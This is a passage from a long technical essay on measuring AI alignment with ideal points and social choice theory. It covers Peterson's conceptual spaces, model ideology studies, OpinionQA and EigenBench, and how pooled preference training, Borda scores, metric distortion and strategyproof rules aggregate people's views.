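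This approach does not require anyone to write down a utility function in advance. Peterson counts this as an advantage, partly because some moral theories, such as those that rank some options as infinitely better than others, have no ordinary utility function. But the map is only used to select a principle, which the system must then apply. Under the cost–benefit principle, an option is right only if its net benefit is at least as large as that of every alternative, so the system still has to measure benefits. The precautionary principle requires "reasonable" measures, and the fairness principle rules out "unfair" inequalities. In a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette objects that using such words begs the question, because people who disagree about what to do will also disagree about what is reasonable or unfair.

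### Do people share a moral map?

Peterson finds the positions by asking people how morally similar pairs of cases are. Shrader-Frechette replies that cases can only be similar in some respect. If one person is thinking about catastrophic consequences and another about fairness, they are answering different questions, so averaging their answers makes no sense. Lokhorst (2018), in the review *Martin Peterson*, makes the same objection and asks why there should be exactly five principles, since four or six would divide the space just as well.

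Peterson answered that his critics were unfamiliar with multidimensional scaling, the statistical technique he uses. Its purpose is to discover the dimensions behind people's judgements, so nobody has to name them beforehand. If s_ij is the rated similarity of cases i and j, and f is a function that converts similarities into distances, the technique looks for positions that make the sum of

(f(s_ij) − d_ij)²

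over all pairs as small as possible.

A 2020 study tested the shared map with 475 students in an engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University. The students rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs of ten cases, two for each principle, and said which principle should apply to each case. Some chose the principles first, and others rated the similarities first. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, misunderstood the instructions or admitted to making too little effort, which left 392 sets of answers. On a three-dimensional map, the two cases for each principle lay close together, whichever task came first. On a two-dimensional map, the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped.

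That answers the objection for group averages, because the same pattern would hardly have appeared twice if everyone had used unrelated standards. But it doesn't answer the objection for individuals. The average correlation between two students' similarity ratings was only 0.29 in one version and 0.23 in the other, and only 9% of students matched all ten cases with the intended principles. The pattern also depended heavily on having two similar cases per principle, and when the researchers kept only one, most of the maps could not be distinguished from chance. The small distances within each pair were more reliable than the large distances between principles. This is a problem for the method because a hard new case will usually lie between the paradigm cases, where the map is least reliable.

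The students rarely said that none of the five principles applied (3–4% of the time). This is a weak reply to Lokhorst, because the researchers had picked the cases to fit those principles. Shrader-Frechette made a similar complaint about the book's own experiments. The book's description of a climate case covered only sustainability and did not mention that poor countries would suffer most from emissions they had not caused. If it had, respondents might have chosen fairness. Shea reports that even with that description, only 41% of the professional philosophers chose sustainability.

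In 2023 Peterson and Gärdenfors proposed using conceptual spaces to measure an AI system's alignment. Such a measure could count how often the system applies the same principle as people do, or record how far its placement of cases is from theirs. These two methods can give different results.

| Who places the case | Position | Squared distance to cost–benefit | To precaution | To autonomy | Principle applied |
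|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | (4, 3) | 13 | 10 | 20 | Precaution |
| System 1 | (3.5, 3) | 10.25 | 13.25 | 18.25 | Cost–benefit |
| System 2 | (6, 5) | 41 | 10 | 20 | Precaution |

System 2 is better aligned for this decision because it applies the same principle as people do, even though it places the case 2.8 units from where they place it. System 1 places the case only half a unit away but applies a different principle. However, a system that misplaces one case as badly as System 2 does may well misplace others, and some of those will be near a boundary, where an error can change which principle the system applies.

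### Language models among politicians and voters

Most measurements of language models use simpler data, such as the models' answers to questions that people have also answered. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models, including several from 2026, with American politicians, judges and voters. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives voting on 1,221 bills, a Supreme Court judge ruling on 1,749 cases, and a voter answering 46 policy questions.

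For the court, they estimated positions with a formula of the form

P(vote for side 1) = F(βθ − α)

where θ is the position of the judge or model, β and α describe the case, and F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. As in the earlier example of policy surveys, this is compatible with ideal points, because θ² cancels out. For voters, they used principal components analysis, which adds up a respondent's answers with weights that make the totals vary as much as possible:

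score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₆a₄₆

This single score accounts for 32% of the variation in the answers, so most of the differences between respondents lie elsewhere.

The results depended on the role. As legislators, the models covered nearly the whole range between the two parties. As judges, they were all to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and as voters, they were all on the Democratic side. Some models moved from one end of the range to the other. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models in Congress and among the most liberal as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse.

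Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a language model has different patterns of response for different roles and instructions, rather than one underlying ideology for researchers to estimate. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) notes that votes in Congress and the text of campaign platforms can also lead to very different ideal points for the same human politicians. A politician presumably has some views behind both the votes and the platform, but it is unclear whether a model has anything comparable. Anyone who reports a model's distance from the public should at least say which role the model was playing.

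An overall position can also hide a model's positions on particular issues. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the models' apparent moderation to strong positions that offset one another. This explanation fits Mistral Large better than the models as a group, because across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

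Being more liberal than the average strong Democrat is less extreme than it sounds. Strong Democrats disagree with one another on some questions, which pulls their average towards the centre. If they give liberal answers 85% of the time on average, a model that gives them 95% of the time is more liberal than that average, but so are many strong Democrats.

To measure how mixed a respondent's views are, Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1 and calculated the variance. The median voter had a variance of 0.79 and the average model 0.60, about the same as strong partisans. But this variance depends only on the share p of answers that are conservative, and equals 4p(1 − p). A variance of 0.79 means a split of about 73% to 27%, and 0.60 means about 82% to 18%. Two models with the same share of conservative answers get the same variance, even if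 one model's conservative answers are all about policing and the other's are scattered over every issue. Only the scores for separate issues distinguish them.

The same researchers compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a scale where the average strong Democrat is at −3.1, this training moved Qwen 2.5 7B to the left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0, and all three ended up at about −2.75. Before the training, they were closer to the political centre, with a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. We would expect the same mix from a model with no consistent view, so the earlier scores don't show that the models held moderate views.

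### Comparing whole distributions of answers

If half the public answers yes to a question and half answers no, the average is an answer nobody gave. Some scores avoid this problem by comparing the full distribution of a model's answers with the public's. The best-known ones date from 2023, and their results are for models that are now obsolete, but the formulas are still worth understanding.

OpinionQA, which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built from American opinion surveys, uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. If the N possible answers have an order, and P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of the model's and the public's answers that fall in the first k options, then

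alignment = 1 − (|P(1) − Q(1)| + … + |P(N − 1) − Q(N − 1)|) / (N − 1)

The researchers average this over all the questions. GlobalOpinionQA, by Esin Durmus and colleagues, compares models with many countries and uses one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. To calculate that distance, we take the average M of the two distributions p and q, measure how far each is from M, and combine the results:

distance = √(½KL(p‖M) + ½KL(q‖M))

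Here KL(p‖M) is the sum of p·log₂(p/M) over the answers. This formula does not depend on the order of the answers, so "yes" is as different from "it depends" as it is from "no".

Suppose a survey asks whether doctors should tell the truth to dying patients who haven't asked for it. Half the public says yes, half says no, and nobody chooses the middle answer, "it depends".

| Model's answers | Score with Wasserstein distance | Score with Jensen–Shannon distance |
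|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Always "no" | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Always "it depends" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half "yes", half "no" | 1 | 1 |

The first score is the same for three models that would treat patients in completely different ways. The second is lower for the compromise, which matches nobody, but is still the same for two opposite models. A model that picks "yes" or "no" at random gets full marks on both. It reproduces the public's disagreement, but each user has only an even chance of getting the answer they agree with.

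Santurkar and colleagues found that the views expressed by language models of the time differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Durmus and colleagues found that a model's answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily bring the answers closer to the views of that language's speakers.

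Other researchers have placed models on the cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from international surveys. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. The distance between a model at x and a country at y is the length of the straight line between them, ‖x − y‖. Yan Tao and colleagues reported in 2024 that several versions of GPT were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They also found that, for most countries, telling the newer versions to answer as someone from that country brought them closer to it.

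A distance on this map leaves out direction. If a country is at (0, 0), models at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are equally far from it, although one is more secular than the country and the other more traditional. People there might mind one much more than the other. Reporting the difference on each axis would solve this, and researchers already need both differences to calculate the distance.

### Does the wording matter?

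Aldahoul and colleagues put the voter questions to the models again with different instructions. They measured agreement with the original answers by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Replacing "pretend" with another verb, or leaving out the pretence, gave an average kappa of about 0.7. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.7 means that 85% of the answers stayed the same and about 14 of the 92 changed. Aldahoul and colleagues consider the positions essentially unaffected by the exact verb. That seems fair for telling a liberal model from a conservative one, but rather generous for ranking models that are close together.

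Asking the models to answer as a language model made more difference, because several then declined to take sides. The averages cover only the 33 models that took a position on at least half the questions under every wording, so they are weak evidence about the other ten.

Answers to a questionnaire may also have little to do with what happens in a conversation. In a randomised experiment, researchers told a model to argue for one side of a policy, and voters who discussed the policy with it moved towards the model's measured position by an average of 3.5 percentage points. When the models had no such instructions, Aldahoul and colleagues detected no persuasion and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

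A further weakness of answering questions one at a time is that a model can endorse every value it is asked about. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, therefore compare how people and models rank competing values, using a method from psychology called the Q-sort. In a typical Q-sort, each participant arranges the same statements on a scale with a fixed number of places at each level, so putting one statement higher means putting another lower. Researchers usually compare two sorts by their correlation r. Since everyone has to use the same set of scores, the squared distance between two sorts is

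2S(1 − r)

where S is the sum of the squared scores, measured from their mean. With five statements scored from −2 to 2, S is 10. If a model swaps a person's top two statements, the squared distance is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. If it swaps the top and bottom statements, the squared distance is 32 and the correlation falls to −0.6. So in this case correlation and distance contain the same information. But a sort shows only relative priorities, and someone who cares deeply about all five values can produce the same sort as someone who hardly cares about any of them.

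### Letting models judge one another

*EigenBench* (Jonathn Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) does not use a fixed human reference point. It ranks models by how well their behaviour fits a constitution, which here means a written list of criteria for a value such as kindness.

1. Two models respond to the same scenario, usually a question from the online forum r/AskReddit. They don't know the criteria, or even that anyone will judge them.
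2. A third model, which doesn't know who wrote the responses, comments on each one and decides which fits the constitution better, or declares a tie. It does this with the responses in both orders, and if it contradicts itself, the result counts as a tie.
3. An extended Bradley–Terry model, which allows ties, learns a list of numbers v for each model's behaviour and a list u for what each judge looks for. In the eyes of judge i, the score of model j is the inner product uᵢ·vⱼ.
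4. These scores determine how much each judge trusts each model, written T_ij. Every judge's trust adds up to 1.
5. The final score of model j is the trust it receives, weighted by the judges' own final scores:

t_j = t₁T_1j + t₂T_2j + … + t_N·T_Nj

The equations have exactly one solution in which the scores add up to 1, even though the last step looks circular. Google's original method for ranking web pages works the same way, with links instead of trust. The weighting can change which model comes first, as in this example with three.

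| | Trust in X | Trust in Y | Trust in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Judge Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Judge Z | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Simple average | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Final score | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

X has the highest simple average because Z strongly favours it. But X and Y place little trust in Z, so Z's judgments get little weight and Y ranks first. This weighting makes sense if models that behave more kindly also judge kindness better. Chang and colleagues admit that the assumption may fail for other traits. For example, a plain-spoken model may be no better than others at recognising plain speaking.

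The judges can also differ about what the criteria mean. Chang and colleagues had one model play 20 historical figures, all applying the same constitution on kindness. The judges differed mainly along a range from secular figures, such as Lenin and the physicist Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis.

Judging the models' behaviour gave very different results from asking them to rate themselves. Eight models rated their own kindness from 1 to 7. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score but ranked sixth on behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score of the eight and ranked third. These models are well behind those of late 2026, but Levine's (2026) slides, *Measuring AI Values*, rank 37 models by the same method.

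Like questionnaire answers, the scores depend on the instructions given to the model. In a test of five models, each playing five roles, such as a Taoist or a corporate assistant, the role accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. The rankings also shifted with the type of scenario, although Chang and colleagues describe the scores as relatively consistent. Here are the kindness scores for the same five models without roles, converted to the scale used for chess ratings.

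| Scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskReddit questions | 1567 | 1530 | 1478 | 1468 | 1419 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1543 | 1538 | 1433 | 1493 | 1468 |
| Requests to assistants | 1568 | 1460 | 1403 | 1559 | 1448 |

Gemini comes first in every row, but Grok moves from fourth place to second, and GPT-4.1 falls from third to last. The wording of the constitution mattered less. Across five versions of a constitution on conservatism, each written by a different model, the scores had a standard deviation of at most 16 points.

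To check the method against known answers, Chang and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to difficult science questions, without giving them the solutions. The resulting ranking was close to the models' true order of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This result may not carry over to values. Models that get a science question right will agree with one another, while those that get it wrong will often make different mistakes, so agreement is a sign of knowledge. With values, agreement may only mean that the models had similar training.

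Comparison with human judges is more relevant. When people judged the models' kindness, the average distance between a person's results and a model's was about the same as between two people's. On this test, a model can substitute for a person about as well as another person can, though neither may be a good substitute if people disagree a lot.

An EigenBench score also doesn't measure distance from anything people want. The scores always add up to 1, so they could all stay the same if every model became equally kinder, and the highest-scoring model could still be far from kind enough. The formula has no ideal amount of kindness, because a judge's score for a model is an inner product, which has no peak.

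Levine, who co-created EigenBench, points out that it measures behaviour, which is imperfect evidence of a system's underlying values. He also argues that adding up several values with fixed weights to get a single number is a category error. EigenBench partly avoids this by producing a separate ranking for each constitution, but it still gives equal weight to the several criteria within each one.

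## Can one ideal point stand for many people?

To measure an AI system's distance from the public's values, a researcher needs a point that represents the public. Even if every person has a stable ideal point on the same axes, there are several ways to combine those points into one, and they can give very different results.

### The median and the mean

Suppose 100 people say how candid an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Sixty have an ideal point at 2 and forty at 9. The median is 2, and the mean is 4.8, which is nobody's ideal point.

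According to Black's median voter theorem, the median ideal point beats every other position in a majority vote if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Everyone with an ideal point at or below the median prefers the median to any proposal above it, because the proposal is further past their peak. They make up at least half of the group, so the proposal cannot win. The same reasoning applies to proposals below the median.

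The proof depends only on which side of the median each person is on, not on how far away they are. If a developer changed the spacing of the scale so that 9 became 20, the median would stay at 2, but the mean would rise to 9.2.

Each position is best by a different measure. The median minimizes the total distance to everyone's ideal points, the mean minimizes the total squared distance, and the midpoint between the two extremes minimizes the distance to whoever is furthest away.

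| Position | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (median) | 280 | 1,960 | 7 |
| 4.8 (mean) | 336 | 1,176 | 4.2 |
| 5.5 (midpoint) | 350 | 1,225 | 3.5 |

Moving the point up slightly from 2 brings it closer to forty people and takes it further from sixty by the same amount, so the total distance increases. With squared distances, people count for more the further away they are, and the two groups balance at 4.8, where 60 × 2.8 equals 40 × 4.2. The choice between the median and the mean therefore depends on how fast a person's loss grows with distance. As the votes in Congress showed, researchers can know people's ideal points fairly well and still know little about how fast that loss grows.

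The median also gives people no reason to lie. The forty people at 9 would like a higher result, but claiming to be at 10 does not change the median. Someone above the median can change it only by claiming to be below it, which lowers it. People can move the mean toward their own position by exaggerating. If all forty claim to be at 10, the mean rises from 4.8 to 5.2, and if the other sixty respond by claiming to be at 0, it falls to 4.

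### Majority voting with two axes

With two axes, usually no position beats all others. For example, among the three users whose ideal points for candour and caution are (7, 6), (5, 4) and (8, 3), two prefer answer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A, so every answer loses to another.

Any other answer has the same problem. The three ideal points form a triangle, and no point lies on all three of the straight lines that extend its sides. Whatever the proposal, at least one of these lines doesn't pass through it. The point on that line nearest to the proposal is closer than the proposal to both of the ideal points on the line, so those two users prefer it and outvote the third.

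In the table below, each proposal beats the one above it by two votes to one. The numbers are squared distances from the users' ideal points.

| Proposal | User at (7, 6) | User at (5, 4) | User at (8, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (6, 5) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| (5.6, 3.8) | 6.8 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| (9, 5) | 5 | 17 | 5 |

After three votes, the group has moved from (7, 4) to (9, 5), a proposal all three users like less.

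Charles Plott showed in 1967 what the exceptions require. If the number of people is odd and exactly one has an ideal point at the proposal, the proposal survives every majority vote only if the others can be paired so that the ideal points in each pair lie on a straight line through the proposal, on opposite sides of it. For example, (5, 5) is unbeatable if five people have ideal points at (5, 5), (3, 5), (9, 5), (5, 2) and (5, 6). Any change brings the proposal closer to at most one member of each pair, and the person at (5, 5) votes against it, so it gets at most two votes. But if the ideal point at (9, 5) moves to (9, 6), it is no longer directly opposite (3, 5), and (4.95, 5.25) beats (5, 5) by three votes to two.

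Without such a balance, majority voting can lead to almost any point in the space. The political scientist Richard McKelvey published this result in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976). He extended it in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979), which proves that a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any two points. The proof assumes only that people's utilities are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. McKelvey notes that someone who controls the order of the votes can therefore usually reach almost any point, even one that everybody likes less than another available option.

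Real committees rarely wander like this, partly because their rules restrict what they may vote on. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), Kenneth Shepsle considered voting on one dimension at a time. If the three users vote first on candour and then on caution, the medians are 7 and 4, so the group settles at (7, 4). But the result depends on the axes. If they vote instead on the total of candour and caution and then on the difference between them, the medians are 11 and 1, which gives (6, 5). Whoever chooses the axes can choose between these two stable outcomes, even though two of the three users prefer (6, 5).

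Geometry also limits how far the group can wander in one vote. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with at most half of the ideal points on each side. For the three users, it is the circle that just fits inside their triangle, with a radius of about 0.87. A proposal can beat another only if it is less than two radii further from the centre of the yolk, so a single vote can move the group outwards by at most about 1.7 units. To reach a distant point, someone has to plan a long series of votes.

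Theorists also use the uncovered set, the options that no other option covers, to narrow down the likely results. Option A covers option B if A beats B and every option that beats A also beats B. For example, (7, 4) covers (9, 5) because all three users prefer (7, 4), so any majority that prefers a third option to (7, 4) also prefers it to (9, 5). Candidates who compete for votes have no reason to propose a covered option, and the uncovered set lies within four radii of the yolk's centre.

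So voting outcomes tend to be fairly central, but usually no single point is the majority's ideal. If a developer keeps replacing an assistant's behaviour with whatever a majority prefers, the order of the tests may determine where the process ends.

### Choosing from rankings alone

If no option beats all the others, a developer could instead choose the one with the smallest total distance from everyone's ideal points. But those distances can't be worked out from people's rankings. The three users' rankings, A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C, are symmetric across the answers, so they give no reason to prefer one answer to another. Yet the total distances are 9.6 for A, 6.8 for C and 6.2 for B, so choosing A would make the total 54% larger than choosing B would.

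A voting rule's metric distortion is the worst case of this loss. It is the largest possible ratio of people's average distance from the option the rule chooses to their average distance from the best option, across all rankings and all positions that fit them.

*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) explains why the ratio cannot always be small. Suppose one person prefers a to b, another prefers b to a, and the two options are four units apart. The first person may be at a and the second halfway between the options, barely preferring b. The total distance is then 2 to a and 6 to b. The same rankings also fit the mirror image, where the totals are 6 and 2, so a rule that always makes the same choice can pick the option with three times the minimum total. Tossing a coin gives an average total of 4 in both cases, which is twice the minimum.

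If at least half of the people prefer an option w to the best option b, then the average distance to w is at most three times the average distance to b. Let D be the distance between w and b. Everyone who prefers w is at least D/2 from b, so the average distance to b is at least D/4. These people are no farther from w than from b, and the others are at most D farther, so the average distance to w exceeds the average distance to b by at most D/2. Since D/2 is at most twice the average distance to b, the average distance to w is at most three times the average distance to b.

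This argument works only when there is an option that majorities support, but in 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved that a factor of 3 is achievable for every set of rankings. A simple later rule, Plurality Veto, achieves this factor. Each option starts with one point for each person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from their least favorite option that still has points, and the last option left wins. With the three users, any of the answers can win, depending on the order of the turns, but even A is well within the factor of 3.

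Rules that use chance can do better, and researchers improved their guarantees quickly in 2026. A random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of one person picked at random, has a distortion of 3 − 2/n for n people, as Frank (2026) notes in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*. Frank's own rule lowers the guaranteed distortion to 2.5, down from the 2.753 other researchers reached in 2024. Shah reached 2.1441, and Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) reached 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. No rule can guarantee less than 2.11264, so little room for improvement remains.

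These guarantees hold for distance, not squared distance. If people's losses grow with the square of distance, the two-person example gives losses of 4 and 20, so any rule that does not use chance has a factor of at least 5.

The guarantees also rely on a shared space. If people's utilities need not come from distances, the best possible factor grows with the number of options. Even if each person's utilities add up to 1, it grows roughly with the square of that number, or with the square root of that number for rules that use chance. Ideal points therefore make it much easier to choose well for a group, provided people have them. But Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a shared space implies that if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must like y too. That is plausible for ice-cream parlours on a street, but less so for moral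 views, because people can support the same policy for different reasons and disagree about the next one.

### What pooled comparisons reward

Developers who pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model are also choosing for a group, even if they think of it as estimation. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, explains that with enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative from the data. The two rankings match because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had, and an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win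 rate.

The Borda winner need not be at the median or the mean. Suppose the 100 people with ideal points at 2 and 9 compare three answers and always choose the nearer one. Two answers are at 2 and 9, and the third is at either 1 or 10.

| Third answer | Win rate of 2 | Win rate of 9 | Win rate of third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| At 10 | 60% | 70% | 20% |

With a third answer at 10, the reward model gives its highest score to the minority's favourite, the answer at 9, even though 60% of people prefer the answer at 2. The answer at 9 gets extra wins because everyone prefers it to the answer at 10. People's values are the same in both rows and the third answer is nobody's favourite, but adding it changes which of the other two scores highest.

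*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example that is even more sensitive to small changes, with two equally large groups and three answers. When the third answer's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%, the method switches from favoring the second answer to favoring the first. Collecting more data with the same mix of answers does not solve this problem.

In another of its examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones.

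| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Pooled training ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average utility. Whether this is a mistake depends on how satisfaction falls with distance from a group's favourite. The first two groups lose most of their satisfaction in the first step away. If their loss grew with the square of distance instead, the first group's utilities would be 0, 3 and 4 and the second group's 4, 3 and 0. Medium summaries would then have the highest average, and ranking them first would be correct.

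The paper also applies the method to a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated a reward for each answer in three political groups. The Borda rule put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of every group. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative produced a different Borda winner. The rewards come from a model of how people answer, so this is an illustration with realistic numbers rather than a test of a deployed system.

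The dependence on alternatives is a particular problem for language models because they often produce many versions of the same answer. According to the 2026 survey, adding several paraphrases of one answer can change the scores that standard reward learning gives to others. Weighting each answer by how much of the space of answers it represents fixes this, but the developer then has to choose a metric for how similar answers are. According to the same survey, if the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, it can also rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other, because the weights that best fit all the remaining comparisons get this one wrong.

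### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz and colleagues adapt the idea of distortion to AI training. They compare the highest average utility a system could have achieved with the average it achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With β = 5, someone picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose there are many answers, and 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With β = 5, every comparison comes out about even, because the majority's weak preference for the ordinary answers balances the minority's strong preference for the special one. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the data do not show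 which answer is special. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a factor better than

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. Without the penalty that keeps an assistant close to its original model, pooled training loses at most the square of this factor, or about 6.4.

The penalty can make the loss much larger. In an example based on their proof, 97% of users value answers a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 3% value only b, at 1. Annotators almost always compare a or b with c. Answer b wins 3.6% of its comparisons and a wins 3.2%, so b gets the higher score. If the original model almost never gives answer c, the penalty keeps the assistant from moving to it. The assistant then chooses b over a, although b's average utility is 0.03 and a's is 0.19. If β is 10 and the majority values a at 0.1, a minority of one user in 5,000 is enough to produce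 the same mistake, and a's average utility is then 500 times b's.

In such cases, the reward model does roughly what developers train it to do. The harm arises because the assistant then chooses between answers that annotators rarely compared with each other. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. Instead of maximising a score, it trains the assistant to give answers that are preferred at least half the time against any alternative policy. But these results all describe worst cases and do not show how often real users' preferences come close to them.

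Collecting more comparisons from each annotator would help more than adding annotators. With only one comparison per annotator, a developer cannot tell a group in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing views. According to the survey, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences under mild conditions. The developer must then record which comparisons came from the same person, and this information is lost when comparisons are pooled anonymously.

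### Rules that do not reward lying

Annotators have a reason to exaggerate if their answers shape an assistant that others will also use. A rule for combining their answers is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The median is strategyproof on one axis. Taking the median on each of several axes is also strategyproof if everyone's preferences are separable, but not otherwise.

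For example, suppose the user at (7, 6) wants blunter answers to contain more warnings, with the cross term of −0.5 from the earlier example. The medians give (7, 4), which is at a squared distance of 4 from this user's ideal point. If the user claims to want candour at 6 instead of 7, the result moves to (6, 4), and the squared distance falls to 3.

If people can have any single-peaked preferences of this smoothly curved kind in several dimensions, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that gives everyone what they want when they all agree. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that more rules are strategyproof when everyone's preferences are linear in the same features. One family of these rules holds a separate vote on each request, and extra support for an answer never makes that answer less likely. People cannot gain by exaggerating, because only the direction of their preference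 counts. Random dictatorship belongs to this family, since choosing a random person for each request gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes.

For the people at 2 and 9, random dictatorship gives 2 with a probability of 60% and 9 with a probability of 40%. The expected total distance is 336, the same as for the mean. But the expected total squared distance is 2,352, twice that of the mean, because the rule always picks 2 or 9 and never a point in between. Random dictatorship gives people no reason to lie about their ideal points, but those who especially dislike being far from their ideal do much worse under it than under the mean.

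Random dictatorship never loses more than a factor of 3 in the metric model, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in theirs. Suppose 99 people slightly prefer one answer and one person badly needs the other. The rule nearly always follows the 99, even if the one person's loss is larger than their combined gains. In the metric model, such a large loss means that the answers are far apart, so the 99 nearly indifferent people must be far from both. Even the best choice then leaves a large total distance, which keeps the ratio small. But people may be nearly indifferent because they don't care much about the question, and the metric model describes them poorly. This extreme pattern did not occur in the four sets of real choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, where random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare.

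Ordinary pooled training can resemble a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show this for an assistant that chooses each answer with the probability it learned, if the annotators label reliably, the requests are like those in training and each annotator's share of the labels is the same for every request. But developers usually train the assistant to maximise the score. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half of the annotators prefer one of two answers, pure maximisation gives that answer every time. A tiny change in the annotators' opinions can then reverse the assistant's behaviour.

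With three or more answers, a developer cannot work out a random dictatorship from pooled comparisons. If half of the annotators rank the answers abc and half cba, every comparison is a tie, and the same happens if half rank them bac and half cab. But a random person's favourite is a or c in the first case, and b or c in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which group sizes could have produced the comparisons, and limit how much each group can gain by misreporting, with the limit depending on the group's size.

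### Authority over people far from the point

None of these results shows that the forty people at 9 should accept an assistant that behaves as if everyone were at 2 or 4.8.

A utilitarian would choose the position with the smallest total loss, because everyone's loss counts equally. John Harsanyi gave this view a formal basis in 1955. He proved that if a group's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk, and treat two options as equal whenever every individual is indifferent between them, they must follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and applying it requires comparing one person's losses with another's. The utilitarian also ignores how a given total is distributed. In an example from the survey, a utilitarian rates an answer worth 2 to everyone the same as one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half.

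A majoritarian would choose 2, because sixty people prefer it to any other position and each person has one vote. This doesn't require comparing how much different people care. But for the same reason, the result would be the same whether the other forty people were at 2.1 or at 10. People may reasonably accept losing a vote if they expect to win others, but a minority that loses every time has less reason to accept it. And with two or more axes, there may be no position that a majority prefers to each alternative.

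Someone who puts the worst-off first would choose 5.5, where nobody is more than 3.5 units from their ideal. Group size makes no difference, so the result would still be 5.5 if 99 people were at 2 and one at 9. The result is also easy to manipulate, since a single person at 9 could move it to 6 by claiming to be at 10.

Comparisons alone do not show who is worst off, because they do not fix the zero of each user's scale. Partly for this reason, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* rejects maximising the lowest reward and argues for maximising the average instead. Ideal points remove part of the difficulty, since everyone's loss is zero at their own ideal. The developer still has to assume that a unit of distance is equally bad for everyone, but the person at 9 might care about candour far more than the people at 2.

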